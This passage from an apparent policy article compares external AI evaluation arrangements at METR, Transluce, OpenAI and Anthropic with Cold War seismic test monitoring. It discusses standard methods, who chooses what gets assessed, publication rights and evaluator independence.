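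Standard methods would help even where the data stay closed. Before the WWSSN, seismologists could not compare records from many stations because the instruments differed. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says the results of AI evaluations are similarly hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent. The software around a model also affects results, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to a published standard, AEF-1. This should make it easier to compare how much freedom evaluators had, though it does not standardise the tests.

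In the test-monitoring programme of the 1990s, seismologists judged scientific merit and officials judged usefulness to the patron. OpenAI's agreements separate these roles only partly. For one of METR's assessments, OpenAI chose the training run, its largest so far, and METR will set its own priorities within it. A fuller separation would let an outside panel choose the subject and allow the company to object only on grounds such as security or privacy.

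The new agreements improve most clearly on Cold War practice in publication rights. Seismologists with security clearances could not publicly discuss the constants in the government's yield formula. METR can at least tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions, so they can judge how much they are taking on trust. Transluce's full findings will go to people who can act on them, but those people sit on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

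Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them for asking questions it dislikes. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke METR's access at any time. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
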